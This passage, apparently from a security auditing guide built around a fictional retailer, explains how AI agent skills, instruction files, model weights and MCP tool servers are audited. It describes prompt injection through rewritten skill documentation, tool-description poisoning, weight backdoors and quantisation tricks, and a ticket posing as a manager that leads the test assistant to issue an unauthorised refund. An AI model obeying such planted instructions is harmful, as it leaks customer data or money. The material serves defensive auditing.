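A skill can become dangerous even if none of its files change. AIR, a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill for designing web pages. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) found no malicious line in the skill's file. The file instructed the agent to read the documentation for Google's design tool Stitch, treat it as correct, and install whatever was missing without bothering the user. Many legitimate skills contain similar instructions. But the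 documentation link led to a site that AIR controlled, and AIR could rewrite the page at any time.

Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. AIR then changed the page the skill sent agents to, so that they collected their users' email addresses but did nothing more harmful. AIR, which has a product to sell, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The weakness doesn't depend on that figure, because scanning a skill can't detect changes made to the page after the scan.

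The web address behind a link can also change owners. AIR found 925 skills in use that took instructions or software from dead links whose addresses it was able to register itself, according to *Partnering with Air*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of AIR's investors. The skills' developers may have made no mistake other than letting a web address expire.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Engineers who use coding agents often keep standing instructions for them in a repository file, commonly named `AGENTS.md`, though some agents look for other names, such as `CLAUDE.md`. The agent reads the file when it starts work, so anyone who can edit it can influence every later task. For example, someone could add an instruction to install packages from a different address or to skip a security test when it fails.

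The auditor lists these files in every folder, because a repository can contain several and agents may read those in subfolders. The auditor then opens each file in a plain-text editor that displays invisible characters, which an attacker can use to hide instructions from a human reader. Downloaded repositories need the same check before anyone opens them with an agent. Larkfield should require a second person to approve changes to these files, as it would for code.

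At Larkfield, the auditor finds an `AGENTS.md` file that any employee can change without approval. Its contents are harmless, so this is an access finding, not a malware finding.

### Listing, pinning and rechecking what components fetch

The cases above show why the auditor should list everything that a model, skill or instruction file fetches while it runs. Larkfield should then pin each item to a fixed version or forbid it, and someone should repeat the review whenever anything changes.

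*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) lists things to search for: scripts that a skill downloads while running, code it imports from outside addresses, settings it fetches from remote servers, and instruction files it loads from untrusted repositories. The auditor should also follow links to any further pages the agent would read. A script may assemble an address from several parts, so the auditor can check network logs from a test run for addresses that don't appear in the text.

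Larkfield's list looks like this:

| What the component fetches | Fixed version? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter's settings refer to the base model by its name on Hugging Face | No | Use the local copy and block the download |
| The returns skill links to a courier's page on prohibited items | No | Copy the text into the skill and review it every quarter |
| The script in the complaints skill contacts an outside address | No | Block it and investigate |
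| The parcel-tracking server requests delivery data | Impossible, because the data changes constantly | Allow only the three couriers' addresses |

As the last row shows, Larkfield can't pin everything. Where it needs live information, it can limit which addresses a component contacts and what the agent may do with the reply. For example, a delivery status shouldn't be able to trigger a refund.

If Larkfield copies the courier's page, though, the assistant may give customers outdated advice until the next review. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to check for updates regularly and approve them, or the pinned versions will accumulate known vulnerabilities.

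Larkfield can detect changes by recording a hash for every file in each skill's folder and checking the hashes whenever the agent starts. This would have caught the setup guide in the Paperclip campaign but not the change to AIR's web page, so the list has to include links. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR counted more than 17,800 public AI add-ons that took instructions from unverified outside sources, so an auditor should expect to find some.

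### How accurate skill scanners are

There are too many public skills for people to read. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* puts the number on skills.sh alone at more than a million. Several companies offer scanners, but three studies from 2026 show that these tools rarely agree:

- *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on a registry called ClawHub. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468 of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was at most 0.082 for any pair.
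- *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38%.
- *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. All five flagged the same 33.

Some disagreement between scanners may be reasonable, and disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills the registry had judged malicious, whereas SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills the registry had judged merely suspicious. The two scanners seem to detect different problems, so a clean result from one is weak evidence of what the other would find.

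To measure errors, researchers need skills already known to be harmful or harmless. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, combined 13 public collections into a test set of 9,740 skills. They tested three scanners and simple classifiers that they trained to recognise malicious skills by their wording. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The makers of the SkillFortify scanner published their own test in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026).

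| Test | Scanner and settings | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Cisco, serious alerts only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | SkillSpector, without a language model | 0% | 0.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Their best word-based classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* | SkillFortify | 92.6% | 0% |
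| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, default settings | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, with a language model | 85% | 67% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Their own system | 85% | 8% |

Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of malicious skills in one study and 91% in another, but the studies tested different skills. Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only each skill's main instructions and counted only high or critical alerts. Truong-Le and colleagues counted the total number of alerts and chose a cut-off using a separate set of skills. An auditor therefore needs to know which settings produced a figure such as 91%, and whether Larkfield uses the same ones.

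SkillFortify's results differ just as much. Its developers generated the harmless skills for their own test, and they acknowledge that real skills, which often run programs and contact websites for good reasons, would be a harder test. The word-based classifier had a similar problem. It flagged 9.4% of harmless skills when its training and test examples came from the same collections but 62.4% when the test examples came from new ones, apparently because it had learned how particular collections were written.

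Truong-Le and colleagues' system did best overall because it also runs each skill. An agent follows the skill's instructions in an isolated sandbox, using invented data. The sandbox blocks dangerous actions and records what the agent tried to do. A language model then assesses this record together with the skill's text and the alerts from ordinary scanning rules. The model's F1 score was 0.70 with the text alone, 0.85 with the sandbox record added, and 0.89 with the scanning alerts added as well.

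If 1% of a registry's skills were malicious, only about one in eleven of this system's alarms would be correct. The system also missed 12 of the 80 malicious skills. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a sandbox run without suspicious behaviour doesn't prove a skill is harmless, because the agent may not attempt every action and may behave differently next time.

Larkfield has only two skills, so the auditor can read both in full. The auditor checks whether each instruction is required by the skill's stated purpose. The returns skill passes. The complaints skill is supposed to summarise emails, but its script also sends them to an outside address. An older copy on an engineer's laptop doesn't contain the line that sends them, so the skill changed between the two downloads.

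The auditor runs the newer script in a sandbox with invented emails and confirms that it tries to send them out. Larkfield should remove the skill and check its network logs to find out which customers' emails have left the company.

### Behaviour trained into the weights

None of these checks would find a backdoor trained into a model. Suppose an attacker trains a language model to approve any refund when a message contains a certain phrase. The training changes many of the model's weights slightly, and nothing in the file marks which ones changed. The file contains no code, its template is clean, its length is right, and its hash matches the publisher's.

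Ordinary conversations probably wouldn't reveal the backdoor either. If the phrase consists of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, far too many to try.

An attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves after quantisation, the rounding that makes Larkfield's GGUF model smaller. Egashira, Staab and colleagues demonstrated this for GGUF in *Mind the Gap*, using the small differences between the original and rounded weights. Safety tests on the maker's original model therefore don't cover the file that Larkfield runs. Converting the model in-house wouldn't help, because a faithful conversion activates the hidden behaviour. Larkfield has to test the finished GGUF file with its adapter attached.

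*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper from a team at Microsoft, describes a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner prompts a model to reproduce pieces of its training data and searches them for possible trigger phrases. It then tries each phrase and checks whether the model's internal activity and answers change in ways that are typical of a backdoor. The user doesn't need to know the phrase or the hidden behaviour in advance.

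The method recovered working triggers from several kinds of model, but it needs access to the weights, so Larkfield couldn't use it on a hosted model. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, such as a fixed sentence. A backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code would be harder to find, because the output would differ each time. The team tested models with up to 14 billion parameters (weights), and many open-weight models are much larger. An attacker who knows how the scanner works might train a model to evade it. An auditor can confirm by experiment any trigger the scanner finds, but can't conclude that a model has no backdoor because the scanner found nothing.

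Larkfield trains its adapter on tickets that customers write, so someone could also try to teach the adapter an unwanted response by sending many messages containing the same odd phrase. The auditor checks whether anyone reviews new tickets before training, and searches them for unusual phrases that appear in many messages.

No test can rule out a backdoor, so Larkfield should limit what the model can do. The order server could refuse any refund above £50 unless a member of staff approves it. That limit would hold whatever phrase a customer typed, as long as the server, not the model, enforces it.

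## Checking the tool servers that models call (MCP)

Any limit on refunds depends on the order server's code, so the auditor has to examine the MCP servers as well as the model that calls them.

### How a model calls a tool

MCP defines the messages that pass between an AI application and a tool server. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, were a forerunner built for a single chatbot. A call takes four steps:

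1. The assistant's software, called the client, sends the server a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the parameters it accepts.
3. The client gives this list to the model along with the customer's question. The model picks a tool and fills in the parameters.
4. The client sends those values to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs its code and returns a result, which the client adds to the model's input.

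The model never sees the code. Larkfield's parcel-tracking server offers one tool, with this entry in the list:

```json
{
  "name": "track_parcel",
  "description": "Look up the delivery status of a parcel.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "number": { "type": "string" },
      "status_page": { "type": "string" }
    }
  }
}
```

When the model calls the tool, the server runs this Python function:

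```python
def track_parcel(number, status_page):
    save_history(number)
    return requests.get(status_page + "?parcel=" + number).text
```

The function looks up the parcel, but it also saves every parcel number, which the description doesn't mention. More seriously, it requests whatever web address arrives in `status_page`, a flaw called server-side request forgery. A customer could ask the assistant to track a parcel at an address inside Larkfield's network, and the server would fetch a page that the customer can't reach directly.

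The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate their inputs and control access, but nothing in the protocol checks that they do. The specification also allows the tool list to vary with the credentials in the request, so the auditor should request the list with the assistant's credentials rather than an administrator's.

A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, describes these labels as hints that clients must not trust unless they trust the server. A read-only label is therefore not evidence that a tool changes nothing.

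### Malicious servers and honest ones with flaws

An attacker who writes a server can put instructions to the model in a tool's description, a technique known as tool poisoning. The model receives the description with the rest of the tool list, so the instructions can affect it even if it never calls that tool. The attacker can also write code that does something the description leaves out, or wait until after a review to change the description or the code.

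A flawed but non-malicious server works as its author intended until someone sends it an input the author didn't expect. The attacker in this case is an outsider, such as a customer who types a strange address into the chat.

An auditor needs different evidence to identify a malicious server than to find coding errors in one written in good faith. The auditor can learn little from an accurate description about whether a server handles bad input safely, and a server with no coding errors can still be malicious. Larkfield should remove a malicious server, but it can usually repair one written in good faith. The auditor often can't tell from the code which kind it is. `save_history` could be left over from a feature the volunteers abandoned, or it could be a way to collect customers' data. The auditor should report what the function does and leave the motive open unless there is other evidence.

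### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Result for `track_parcel` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the description with the code | Hidden functions and side effects | Flaws in code that matches its description | Finds the undeclared history |
| Match code patterns | Risky functions and missing safeguards | Whether an outsider can reach them | Flags `requests.get` |
| Trace untrusted input | A path from a parameter to a dangerous operation | Excessive permissions, and flaws it has no rules for | Finds that `status_page` reaches `requests.get` unchecked |
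| Run the server in isolation | What the code does when called | Anything the test doesn't trigger | Confirms that the server fetches a page from a private test address |

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, made the first kind of check on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Their program, DCIChecker, collects the code behind each tool and asks a language model whether the tool's description and code agree and, separately, whether they disagree. If the answers conflict, a third prompt compares the reasons for each. The model found 47% of the mismatches in a set of real tools when asked only whether the description and code agreed. It found all of them when asked only whether they disagreed, but about a fifth of its alarms were wrong. An auditor who uses a language model to make this check should ask both questions.

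DCIChecker found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.9%) across 35% of the servers. Another 2,170 tools had no description. The most common mismatch was a description that overstated what the code could do, probably through carelessness in most cases. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts but returned exchange rates. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere, and these matter most to a security audit.

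Shi and colleagues report that DCIChecker caught 97% of mismatches, but it had already flagged half of the tools in that test. People found 5 mismatches among 200 tools it had passed. If that rate holds for all 15,123 tools it passed, it missed about 380 mismatches and caught roughly 83%.

A scanner that reads only the tool list has much less evidence to use. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's mcp-scanner in a mode that searches descriptions and parameters for suspicious text. It caught 15.9% of the tampered cases and flagged 16.3% of the clean ones, so its alarms were no better than chance. It missed hidden instructions in unfamiliar wording and couldn't detect tampering that changed only the code.

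Pattern matching on code produces many more alarms. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) searched 222 popular Python servers, mainly with CodeQL and Joern, two programs for querying source code. They found 15,962 possible weaknesses in 191 of the servers (86%). Almost half of the possible weaknesses were cases of missing authorisation or authentication, which may be harmless in a server that runs on one person's computer and accepts no network connections. The study doesn't give the share that proved exploitable.

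Kumar and colleagues also gave each type of weakness a risk score, using ratings and counts from two public catalogues run by MITRE:

risk = likelihood of attack × likelihood of exploit × ways to introduce the weakness × severity × number of consequences

They combined these scores for each server and rated 66% of the 191 servers as high or very high risk. The risk bands are relative to the other servers in the study, and the catalogue ratings describe a type of weakness in general. An auditor can use such scores to decide what to read first, but shouldn't report them as the severity of a particular flaw.

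The third kind of check, taint analysis, treats every tool parameter as untrusted and follows its value through the code. It raises an alarm if the value reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a command or opening a file, without passing through a suitable safeguard. This avoids many of the false alarms that pattern matching raises. For example, it would not flag a call to `requests.get` with a fixed courier URL.

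Running the server avoids the problem of reading unfamiliar code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a tool that uses both approaches on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its code analysis caught both Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, which it couldn't parse properly. Its sandbox tests caught all nine. Real flaws are often harder to trigger than deliberate ones, so the sandbox tests may miss some in real servers.

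*MCP-38* (2026) compared five MCP security tools against a list of 38 threat types and found that, even combined, they covered at most 18.

### SCAN-MCP and other scanners

In *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), Zha, Li and colleagues present SCAN-MCP, which combines code tracing with a language model's judgement. It works in three stages:

1. It finds each tool and the code that runs when a client calls it. A language model suggests the match, and an ordinary program checks the suggestion against the source.
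2. The model identifies untrusted inputs and dangerous operations, then proposes paths between them, either inside one tool or across several. Fixed rules discard implausible paths and any chain of more than four tools.
3. For each remaining path, the model writes an attack plan with specific inputs and a visible effect, such as the appearance of a new file. The result counts as a report.

A person can then follow the plan on an isolated virtual machine. Zha and colleagues consider a finding confirmed only if the predicted effect occurs.

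They collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025. SCAN-MCP couldn't match about 11% of the tools to their code, so it left them out. It made 27,123 reports on the rest, and people have not confirmed most of them. For a closer test, the team drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by programming language and by where the servers came from. They ran four other methods on the same sample and tried to reproduce every report:

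| Method | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |
| Language model alone | 126 | 64 | 50.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 36.6% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19.1% |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Semgrep, a widely used program that searches code for patterns, often flagged risky functions that no outsider could reach. AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent scanner that uses a language model, reported some harmless behaviour, such as ordinary error messages, as flaws. The language model tested on its own was the same one SCAN-MCP uses, but it was given the raw code without SCAN-MCP's preparation and filters. Cisco's scanner ran in a mode that checks whether code matches its description, so it mostly looked for a different kind of problem.

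The team tested its own tool, and independent testers might get worse results. A report also counted as unconfirmed if testing it required a login or an outside service the team didn't have, so some unconfirmed reports may be correct.

The 82.7% may not apply to the full collection either. SCAN-MCP produced 1.5 reports per server in the sample but 2.7 overall. Reports involving several tools made up 13% of all reports in the sample and 31% overall. Multiplying 27,123 by 0.827 would therefore give a misleading count of real flaws.

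Precision also doesn't measure how many flaws a scanner missed. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP didn't report. SCAN-MCP's own filters also discarded 44 real flaws, along with 325 reports that the team couldn't confirm. With the filters off, SCAN-MCP made 519 reports on the sample, of which the team confirmed 168.

Larkfield has only three servers, so it makes sense to turn the filters off. At the sample's average rate, the unfiltered version would produce about 16 reports on them and the filtered version four or five, and an auditor can check 16. Using the filters may be a sensible trade for someone scanning 10,000 servers.

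### Tools that are dangerous in combination

Two tools that each pass inspection can still be dangerous together. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool rejects dangerous commands, such as the one that deletes files. But an attacker can use the first tool to write the forbidden command to a file, then ask the second to run that file. The server accepts the request because it doesn't contain the forbidden word.

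Ordinary code tracing misses this because neither tool's code calls the other. The connection exists only when a model or a user calls the tools in that order. To look for such connections, SCAN-MCP takes every ordered pair of tools on a server and asks a language model whether one tool's output or side effects could feed or enable the other.

In the 100-server sample, it reported 20 flaws that needed a sequence of tools, and the team confirmed 19 of them on nine servers. They then reset each server to the same clean state and called only the last tool, with the same privileges and several variations of the input, but couldn't reproduce any of the 19 effects. A different input might still have worked, but this is good evidence that the earlier steps were necessary. An auditor who tested each tool separately would probably have missed all 19 flaws.

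In one sequence, a model using a browser-control server could open an attacker's website, click its upload button and send it a private file from the computer. The vendor at first considered the report outside its security scope, but fixed the file-upload code about two weeks later.

SCAN-MCP examines combinations within one server only. Larkfield's most dangerous combinations cross from one server to another, so the auditor has to look for them by hand. The order server has tools to find an order and issue a refund, and the ticket server has tools to read a ticket and send a reply. The auditor sorts these tools and `track_parcel` into three groups:

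- tools that return text written by outsiders: reading a ticket and tracking a parcel
- tools that return private data: finding an order and reading a ticket
- tools that change something or send data out: issuing a refund, sending a reply and tracking a parcel, because `track_parcel` will contact any address

The danger comes from sequences that begin in the first group and end in the third. For instance, a ticket might contain an instruction for the assistant to find another customer's order and include the delivery address in the reply, or to refund someone else's order.

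The auditor tries these sequences on a test copy with invented customers. The assistant refuses the first request but follows the second when it appears in the ticket as a message from a manager. The order server then pays the refund because it does not check whether the order belongs to the customer in the conversation.

### Confirming a flaw through the model

VIPER-MCP, from Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), automates this kind of test for flaws inside a single tool. It traces untrusted input through a server's code, then writes ordinary-language requests that might make a model trigger the flaw. It sends them to an agent connected to the server and checks whether a harmful value reaches a dangerous operation. It rewrites the request if the agent chooses the wrong tool, and adjusts the value if the agent chooses the right tool but the attack still fails.

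Getting an attack through a model often takes several attempts because models tend to correct suspicious input. In one test, the agent kept changing the quotation marks in a malicious file path, which made it harmless. VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to produce a working attack. One failed attempt by an auditor is therefore weak evidence that a server is safe. These corrections are also a poor defence, since a patient attacker can get past them.

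The team ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 public code repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which have CVE numbers so far. They also compared it with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 harmless ones:

| Scanner | Harmless servers flagged | Vulnerable servers missed |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner, with a language model | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |
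| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |

These error rates favour VIPER-MCP, because it had discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. The ten it missed had types of flaw that it doesn't look for, so they were presumably all among the other 63, which would mean it missed 15.9% of those. VIPER-MCP covers only three types of flaw, which let an attacker make the server run their commands, request a web address of their choice, or open files outside the permitted folder. The experts who selected the harmless servers checked for input-handling flaws of this kind, so a scanner's correct report of some other problem would have counted as a false positive.

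VIPER-MCP's results also depend on which language model it uses. In a separate test on the vulnerable servers, it triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of them when GPT-5.4-mini wrote and judged the attacks, but in two at most with Claude Haiku 4.5, because that model refused to write attacks. An auditor who gets a clean result should check the log for refusals before accepting it.

The full process averages about 15 minutes per server. It requires source code and a server that can run in isolation, so Larkfield's auditor could use it on the order and parcel-tracking servers but not on the ticket server, which the help-desk vendor runs on its own machines.

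### Servers on the open internet

Source code doesn't show how a running server is configured. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the internet four times in July 2026, found 640 working MCP servers and tested 414 of them.

Of those 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, a standard way to give programs limited access without sharing a password. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but many systems use other protection, such as a fixed token or key. In the third search, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials, which is a better measure of how many were open. The 91.8% may also be too high for MCP servers in general, because the tests left out servers that rejected the first connection.

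Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to let anyone run operating-system commands without logging in. This count relies on the tools' names and descriptions, so it may include some that do less than described. Padilla also confirmed 68 flaws by hand and reported them to the servers' maintainers. Nobody has yet measured the error rates of the automated tests behind the study's larger counts.

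Of the 464 servers found in the third search, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later. Many were probably experiments or temporary copies. The riskiest servers were less likely to disappear, with 9 of 41 gone. A test result for an outside server can therefore go out of date within days, and the same flawed code may reappear at a new address.

### Checking Larkfield's three servers

Servers that stay online can change too. The auditor saves the full tool list from each server, including every description, and Larkfield compares it with a new copy each day. Padilla's testing tool makes a similar comparison after 30 seconds, or after calling a tool, but it checks only names and parameters, so it would miss a malicious change to a description alone.

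Larkfield also has to know which copy of the list the model received. The version of MCP released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lets a server specify how long clients may reuse an old list, so the assistant may keep using a poisoned description for a while after the server's author removes it.

A server's code can change even when its list stays the same. Larkfield can pin the code of the parcel-tracking server, but it has to rely on the vendor to announce changes to the ticket server.

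| Check | Order server | Ticket server | Parcel-tracking server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Larkfield's own code, which the auditor reads | The vendor's private code, which the auditor can't read | Public code from a volunteer project, which the auditor reads |
| Version | The running copy matches the latest build | The vendor doesn't publish version numbers | The start-up command fetches the newest release |
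| Permissions | Its database account can delete orders, which no tool needs to do | It can read staff tickets as well as customers' | It can reach the whole office network |
| Authentication | None: any program on the office network can request a refund | Requires a token | Accepts calls only from the assistant's machine |
| Combinations | Pays a refund after a false instruction in a ticket | Supplies the false instruction | Could send private data to any web address |
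| Behaviour after updates | Repeat the tests after every build | Compare the tool list daily and request notice of changes | Compare the list and read the code changes before each upgrade |

Larkfield should repair the order server first because it handles money. The server should identify the program calling it, check that each order belongs to the customer in the conversation, and enforce the refund limit itself. On the parcel-tracking server, an engineer can remove the `status_page` parameter and let the code choose from three fixed courier addresses. The auditor then repeats the attacks that worked, along with a normal refund and a normal parcel lookup, to confirm that the repairs stop the attacks without breaking the service.

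## Matching components against known vulnerabilities

A tool server can pass all these tests and still depend on a library with a published flaw. Public catalogues list such flaws and the versions they affect, so the auditor doesn't need to rediscover them. Software can do most of the comparison between those catalogues and Larkfield's inventory, but people have to decide which matches matter there and look for exposures that the catalogues leave out.

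### The catalogues and how to search them

Software companies, security firms and other authorised bodies write CVE records, so the records vary in quality. NIST runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which includes every CVE record. NIST has traditionally added a severity score to these records, along with a standard product name, called a CPE, that scanners can search for.

GitHub's advisory database lists each flaw under the name an engineer would type to install the affected package, along with the range of affected versions. OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), a service that Google started, collects records in this form from many databases, including GitHub's and one for Python packages.

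A single flaw can therefore appear under several names. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) gives three aliases for the flaw in Larkfield's version of PyTorch, including CVE-2025-32434, and uses the package name `torch`. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists the same flaw under "Linuxfoundation Pytorch", so a search for either name can easily miss the other record.

At Larkfield, the matching takes five steps:

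1. The auditor takes the source, name and exact version of every component from the merged inventory. PyTorch becomes `pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1`.
2. A scanner looks up each package in OSV or GitHub's database and compares the installed version with the affected range. For software that didn't come from a package collection, the auditor searches the NVD by product name.
3. The auditor merges records that share an alias. Otherwise the PyTorch flaw could appear on the list four times.
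4. For each flaw, the auditor notes the installed version, the affected range, the first fixed version, and every machine or image that contains the component.
5. The auditor records the date of the scanner's database, because the same scan may give a different answer next week.

Suppose the scan of Larkfield's container image returns 47 records, which describe 31 different flaws. Some may be false alarms. Linux distributions often fix a flaw in an old version of a program without changing its main version number, so a scanner that compares only that number will still report the flaw.

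### What the main scanners read

| Scanner | What it reads | Main sources of flaw data | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSV-Scanner | Lock files, component lists, source folders, container images | OSV | Flaws that appear only under an NVD product name |
| Grype | Container images, folders, component lists | GitHub advisories, Linux distributions, the NVD | Python flaws that only the NVD lists, unless the user turns on product-name matching |
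| Trivy | Container images, folders, code repositories, component lists | GitHub advisories, Linux distributions | Python lock files in an image scan, and installed Python packages in a folder scan |
| pip-audit | Python environments and requirements files | PyPI or OSV | Everything that isn't a Python package |

The choice of input can matter more than the choice of scanner. A scan of Larkfield's lock files alone would miss the eight packages that the build script installs, including Ray, a framework that spreads AI work across several machines. The auditor therefore scans the finished image as well.

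Running a second scanner helps only if it uses different data. Grype and Trivy both rely heavily on GitHub's advisories for Python packages, so they will tend to miss the same flaws.

Scanners may also skip packages without failing. Engineers often install PyTorch from the project's own site, where the version number has a suffix for the type of processor, such as `2.5.1+cu124`. PyPI doesn't list that exact version, so pip-audit may report that it couldn't check the package and carry on. With the `--strict` option, it fails with an error instead. The auditor should compare the number of packages a scanner checked with the number in the inventory.

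Scanners need the same scrutiny as other software, since attackers have compromised Trivy itself.

### Ranking the matches

Larkfield's engineers can't repair 31 flaws at once, so the auditor has to rank them. CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access they need and how much damage they could do. EPSS (the Exploit Prediction Scoring System) estimates the chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used.

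These ratings describe a flaw in general. The auditor also needs to check reachability, or whether an attacker's input can get to the vulnerable code in the system being audited.

A flaw can have a high CVSS score and a low EPSS score, because CVSS measures how much damage an attack could do and EPSS measures how likely one is. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the PyTorch flaw a severity of 9.3, but Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* lists an EPSS score of only 0.225%. Attackers would exploit about two out of 1,000 flaws with that score within a month. EPSS may underestimate the likelihood of attacks that arrive inside a model file, since it relies partly on sensors that monitor network traffic.

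CISA combined several of these factors in Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which it issued to US federal agencies in June 2026. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists the four questions used to set each deadline: whether the flaw is in KEV, whether untrusted people can reach the machine over a public network, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them total or partial control.

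| Situation | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Exposed, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
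| Exposed and automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |

Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, points out that the directive doesn't give every flaw in KEV the same deadline. Five of the 16 combinations have a three-day deadline.

The directive doesn't bind Larkfield, but CISA (2026) recommends its approach to other organisations. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch. It also warns that organisations may struggle to find out whether an attack can be automated.

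Larkfield's inference server isn't reachable from the internet, so the deadline for fixing the PyTorch flaw would be 60 days or the next major upgrade. But an attacker can get a malicious model onto the server by publishing it and waiting for Larkfield to download it. The auditor should treat downloaded files as a form of exposure, even though CISA's definition covers only network access.

### The PyTorch flaw at Larkfield

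OSV lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected by CVE-2025-32434, and 2.6.0 as the first fixed version. Larkfield's 2.5.1 is therefore a correct match.

The flaw is in weights-only mode, PyTorch's restricted loader for pickle files. The advisory that Docker Scout reproduces credits Ji'an Zhou with discovering that a malicious file could still run commands in this mode. Whether that matters at Larkfield depends on how the server loads its embedding model:

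| File and loading method | Does the flaw apply? | Can the file run harmful code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle on 2.5.1, without weights-only mode | No, because the flawed mode is off | Yes, because nothing restricts it |
| Pickle on 2.5.1, in weights-only mode | Yes | Yes, if its maker exploits the flaw |
| Pickle on 2.6.0 or later, in weights-only mode | No | Not through this flaw |
| Safetensors on 2.5.1 | No, because the loader doesn't use pickle | No, because the format holds no instructions |

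A version scanner would give the same critical alert for all three rows with PyTorch 2.5.1. Larkfield's malicious embedding model was in the first row, so it didn't need to exploit the flaw. Unrestricted pickle loading is a documented feature and has no CVE number.

Larkfield has since chosen a safetensors replacement, which removes this danger from the embedding model, but it may remain elsewhere in the system. The auditor searches Larkfield's code and its libraries for other uses of `torch.load`, the function that opens PyTorch's pickle files. The inference server no longer uses it, but the machines that retrain the adapter do, because the training program saves its progress in pickle files and reads them back after an interruption. Anyone who can overwrite one of those files could run code on the training machines, so the flaw matters there whenever the program uses weights-only mode.

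Code searches can miss calls that a Python program makes indirectly. To check for these, the auditor changes `torch.load` on a test copy of the inference server so that any call to it stops the program with an error, then starts the server and sends it ordinary requests. No error occurs, which is good evidence that the server does not call `torch.load` in normal operation, although a rarely used feature could still do so.

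### Recording the decision in a VEX statement

Without a record of this work, the next scan will raise the same alarm and somebody will have to investigate it again. A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement records whether a flaw affects a particular product. Its status can be "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". This is the central part of a statement for Larkfield's inference image, in a format called OpenVEX:

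```json
{
  "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-2025-32434" },
  "products": [{
    "@id": "pkg:oci/larkfield-inference@sha256:7be1...",
    "subcomponents": [{ "@id": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1" }]
  }],
  "status": "not_affected",
  "justification": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path",
  "impact_statement": "The server loads no pickle files and does not call torch.load."
}
```

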